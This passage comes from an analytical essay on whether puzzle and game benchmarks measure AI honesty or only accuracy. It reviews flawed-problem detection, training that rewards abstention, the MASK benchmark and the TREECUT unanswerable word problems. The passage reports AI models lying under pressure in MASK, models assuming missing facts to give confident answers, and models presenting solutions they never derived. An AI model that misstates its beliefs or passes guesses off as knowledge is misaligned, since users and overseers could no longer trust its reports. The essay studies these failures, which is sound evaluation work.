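| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

No model identified more than half of the flaws on an average attempt. But GLM-5 found nearly three-quarters of them at least once (last column), so many of its failures were on problems whose flaw it found on other attempts.

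Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between solving hard problems and identifying flawed ones is only 0.35. Larger models and longer reasoning steadily improved performance on the hard problems but not on the flawed ones. With more reasoning effort and a larger token budget, the share of hard problems that gpt-oss-120b solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, with no comparable trend on the flawed ones. Son and colleagues leave the reason to future work. General ability may explain most of the agreement between games and the terminal, but it evidently explains much less here.

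The main results don't include how often models found imaginary flaws in sound problems. GLM-5 ranks first on flawed problems and ninth on sound ones, so it may be more likely than the others to call any problem flawed. A fair comparison needs the rate of these false alarms, as does a test of impossible puzzles.

A game test did give a useful warning about Qwen3-235B. In *HardcoreLogic* it was among the best of 21 models overall but fifteenth on the unsolvable puzzles, and in *Soohak* it was far behind every other model on flawed problems. The two studies may not have used the same version, but in both the model seems to have tended to answer even when the problem was unsolvable or flawed.

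These results also show that solving a hard problem, spotting a flawed one and admitting that a log lacks an answer are different skills, and that the same model can do well at one and badly at another. Anyone claiming that a game test predicts confabulation outside games therefore needs to specify which kind of confabulation it predicts.

### Does training on games help elsewhere?

In *Game-RL*, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained three small vision-language models on pictured games and tested them on other visual tasks. Their dataset, GameQA, has about 140,000 questions from 30 games, including Sudoku, tangrams and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The code that runs each game also supplies the pictures and correct answers. After reinforcement learning on 5,000 of these questions, the models' average scores on seven benchmarks of visual mathematics, charts and general knowledge rose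 by 1.90 to 2.65 percentage points. In a separate comparison on one model, games added 2.4 points and each of three mathematics datasets added between 1.6 and 2.9, so the games were about as useful as the mathematics data.

These are gains in ability, and none of the seven benchmarks measures honesty. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so a model received no more for "I can't tell" than for a wrong guess. Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee fewer false answers. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly, abstains on 5% and gets 45% wrong. If training raises its accuracy to 52.65% but eliminates the abstentions, its share of false answers rises to 47.35%. Tong and colleagues don't report abstentions, so this may have happened in their experiments.

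They do offer some evidence that the training improved perception. They compared one model's answers from before and after training by hand, and the published percentages appear to describe 140 answers from the general benchmarks. The trained model read the picture better in 19 of these and worse in 8. Its reasoning in text was better in 12 and worse in 9, a difference that could easily be chance. A model that reads charts more accurately will make fewer false claims about them, but the improved accuracy wouldn't make it more likely to admit when it can't read one.

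Training can reward abstention directly, as Peng and colleagues did with text puzzles. In their scheme, the model earns 1 point for a correct solution, or for correctly reporting that a puzzle is unsolvable. It loses half a point for calling a solvable puzzle unsolvable. It can also say that a puzzle is beyond its capabilities, which earns

λ(τ − β),

where β is the share of the model's current group of attempts that are correct, τ is a target that rises towards 1 during training, and λ sets the size of the reward. Admitting defeat therefore pays only when the model's success rate is below the target.

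The small model Qwen3-4B improved greatly on the kinds of problem it had practised, and much less evenly on two puzzles it hadn't:

| Qwen3-4B, before → after training | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems identified |
|---|---|---|
| Practised kinds | 43.4% → 69.4% | 38.8% → 87.5% |
| 8-puzzle | 21.6% → 26.4% | 0.0% → 15.8% |
| Zebra logic grids | 2.0% → 8.8% | 69.0% → 87.0% |

The 8-puzzle gain is real but small, since the trained model still missed five in six of the impossible boards. The logic-grid score was higher, at 87%, but the model solved fewer than one in ten of the solvable grids. It could have reached 87% by calling nearly every grid unsolvable, and the published scores don't rule this out. So abstention carried over to some extent, but the scores don't show that the model's ability to tell solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones also carried over.

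Training only on solvable problems had opposite effects on different models. The table shows how many unsolvable problems each model identified, with and without the half-point penalty for wrongly calling a problem unsolvable.

| Unsolvable problems identified | Before training | After, no penalty | After, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 62.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.7% | 68.8% | 4.2% |
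| Llama3-8B | 34.6% | 4.1% | not reported |

Peng and colleagues conclude that models can't learn to detect unsolvable problems without examples of them. Their results don't fully support this, because detection rose by more than 20 points in both Qwen models when there was no penalty. However, the smaller model solved no more problems than before, so it may only have become more likely to answer "unsolvable". The penalty's effect on that model is easier to explain, because when every training problem is solvable, answering "unsolvable" can only lose points, and the model learns to stop doing it.

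### Can a model learn "I don't know" from mathematics?

The widest test of whether learned abstention carries over to other tasks uses mathematics instead of games. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small text models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Ordinary training made the models abstain less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The reward did not penalise wrong answers, so it favoured guessing.

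The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to them. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary training, then the result of training that included the unanswerable problems.

| Model | Unanswerable maths declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Answerable school maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|
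| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The factual column is striking because the training contained only mathematics. But the evidence isn't enough to support Song and colleagues' conclusion that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge and weren't relying on superficial cues. The factual set consists entirely of unanswerable questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", and all the answerable questions in the study are mathematical. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would therefore have scored 100% on the factual set. Adding a few hundred answerable factual questions, such as "what is the capital of France?", would show whether the models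 could tell the two kinds apart.

The training data also contained errors. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, they found that about 87% were unanswerable. The rest had answers, so the training rewarded the model for declining problems it might have solved. This may have contributed to the lower scores on answerable problems, such as Qwen2.5-7B's drop from 55% to 47% on one set of harder competition problems.

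The reward could teach the model to notice flawed questions, but it gave the model no reason to admit that a sound problem was too hard for it, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both received no reward on answerable problems. Peng and colleagues address this by rewarding the reply "beyond my capabilities", although their trained Qwen3-4B used such replies on only about 7% of problems.

Teaching a small model to abstain more often outside its training material is therefore easy. But none of the three studies trains a model on games and then counts its false claims and unnecessary abstentions in another field, which would be needed to show that training on games reduces confabulation elsewhere.

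### Honesty or accuracy?

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, argue that many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy. Their definitions compare three things: the truth, what the model believes and what it states. Inaccuracy is a false belief, while lying keeps its traditional meaning of contradicting one's own belief in order to mislead. Applied to a chessboard on which the square d4 is empty, the definitions give four cases:

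| Belief | Statement | Belief accurate? | Lie, if meant to mislead? | Verifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d4 is empty | "d4 is empty" | Yes | No | True |
| A rook is on d4 | "A rook is on d4" | No | No | False |
| d4 is empty | "A rook is on d4" | Yes | Yes | False |
| A rook is on d4 | "d4 is empty" | No | Yes | True |

A verifier checks only whether a model's statement is true, but MASK also tries to identify the model's belief. It has 1,500 text examples, each built around a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In each example, one prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. MASK also questions the model neutrally about the fact at least three times and, if the answers agree, treats them as the model's belief. A language model extracts the claims from the replies, and a program compares them. Ten leading models of early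 2025 lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of the examples.

Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation may exaggerate the decline in honesty. Ren and colleagues count a model as lying only if it contradicts a consistent belief, and their honesty score is one minus the share of lies. A weak model that gives a different answer each time has no belief by this standard and can't lie, so its ignorance raises its honesty score. Even so, the results don't support the idea that more accurate models are more honest under pressure.

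On this view, game tests measure competence. Reasoning nearly eliminated GPT-5.5's chess errors, but it would be odd to say that reasoning made the model more honest. Ren and colleagues left out silly or plainly fictional scenarios because false statements without consequences may not involve real deceit. The same objection applies to many game positions.

The opposing case starts from a broader idea of honesty, which includes not presenting a guess as knowledge. Someone who claims to have solved a puzzle they gave up on is being dishonest, even if their only motive is to finish the task. Games can test for this when a model has a fair chance to report that it found no solution, particularly if it acknowledged the failure in its reasoning.

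*TREECUT* (Ouyang, 2025), a study of word problems, shows why the reasoning matters. It generated questions about food prices and removed one necessary fact from each. In one example, a burger costs 14 dollars, the price of scrambled eggs is given relative to the burger, and the price of a sandwich is given relative to the eggs. Removing the sentence that links eggs to burgers leaves one equation with two unknown prices, so there is no way to work out the price of the sandwich. The prompt told the models to say when a question lacked enough information. A second version added six worked examples, three of them unanswerable.

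| Unanswerable questions given an answer | Shortest, no examples | Shortest, six examples | Longest, no examples | Longest, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 44.0% | 3.2% | 25.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 18.4% | 64.0% | 51.0% |

Both models are now old, but they seem to have failed for different reasons. On the short problems, o3-mini tended to notice that a fact was missing and then assume a value to finish. It solved every answerable problem in a sample, and a few examples nearly eliminated its invented answers, so it could evidently recognise the gap. The examples helped GPT-4o much less, and Ouyang concludes that it had real difficulty recognising unanswerable problems. A verifier would mark both models' answers false, but only o3-mini's resemble a failure of honesty, and only if it hid its assumption. An answer that states the assumption, such as "If eggs cost 8 dollars,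 the sandwich costs 11", is true even though the problem is incomplete.

The broader view seems right for these errors, in which a model's solution contradicts its own reasoning, because they show how the model reports what it has worked out. It seems wrong for most of the others, such as a miscounted row or a misplaced knight, which show what the model can perceive or work out. A tester can find the contradictions by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. *HardcoreLogic*'s forced answers, in which a model reported a solution it had never derived, also belong with the reporting errors.

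Games could also test for lying in the narrower sense. A tester could ask a model several times, neutrally, what is on d4 in a chess position, then have it write a report for a tournament official on behalf of a player who would benefit from a rook there. If the model named the contents of the square in a fixed format, a program could compare the truth, the neutral answers and the report. MASK relies on a language model for this comparison, and that model's verdicts matched those of human labellers in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

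Two difficulties would remain. First, consistent answers are only indirect evidence of belief. Models repeatedly gave the same false answers about the altered chessboards in *VLMBias*, and MASK's method would treat these as sincere beliefs. Second, a poker player who bluffs is following the rules, and everyone at the table expects it, so the false statement would have to go to someone outside the game who relies on the model for the truth, such as the official reading the report.
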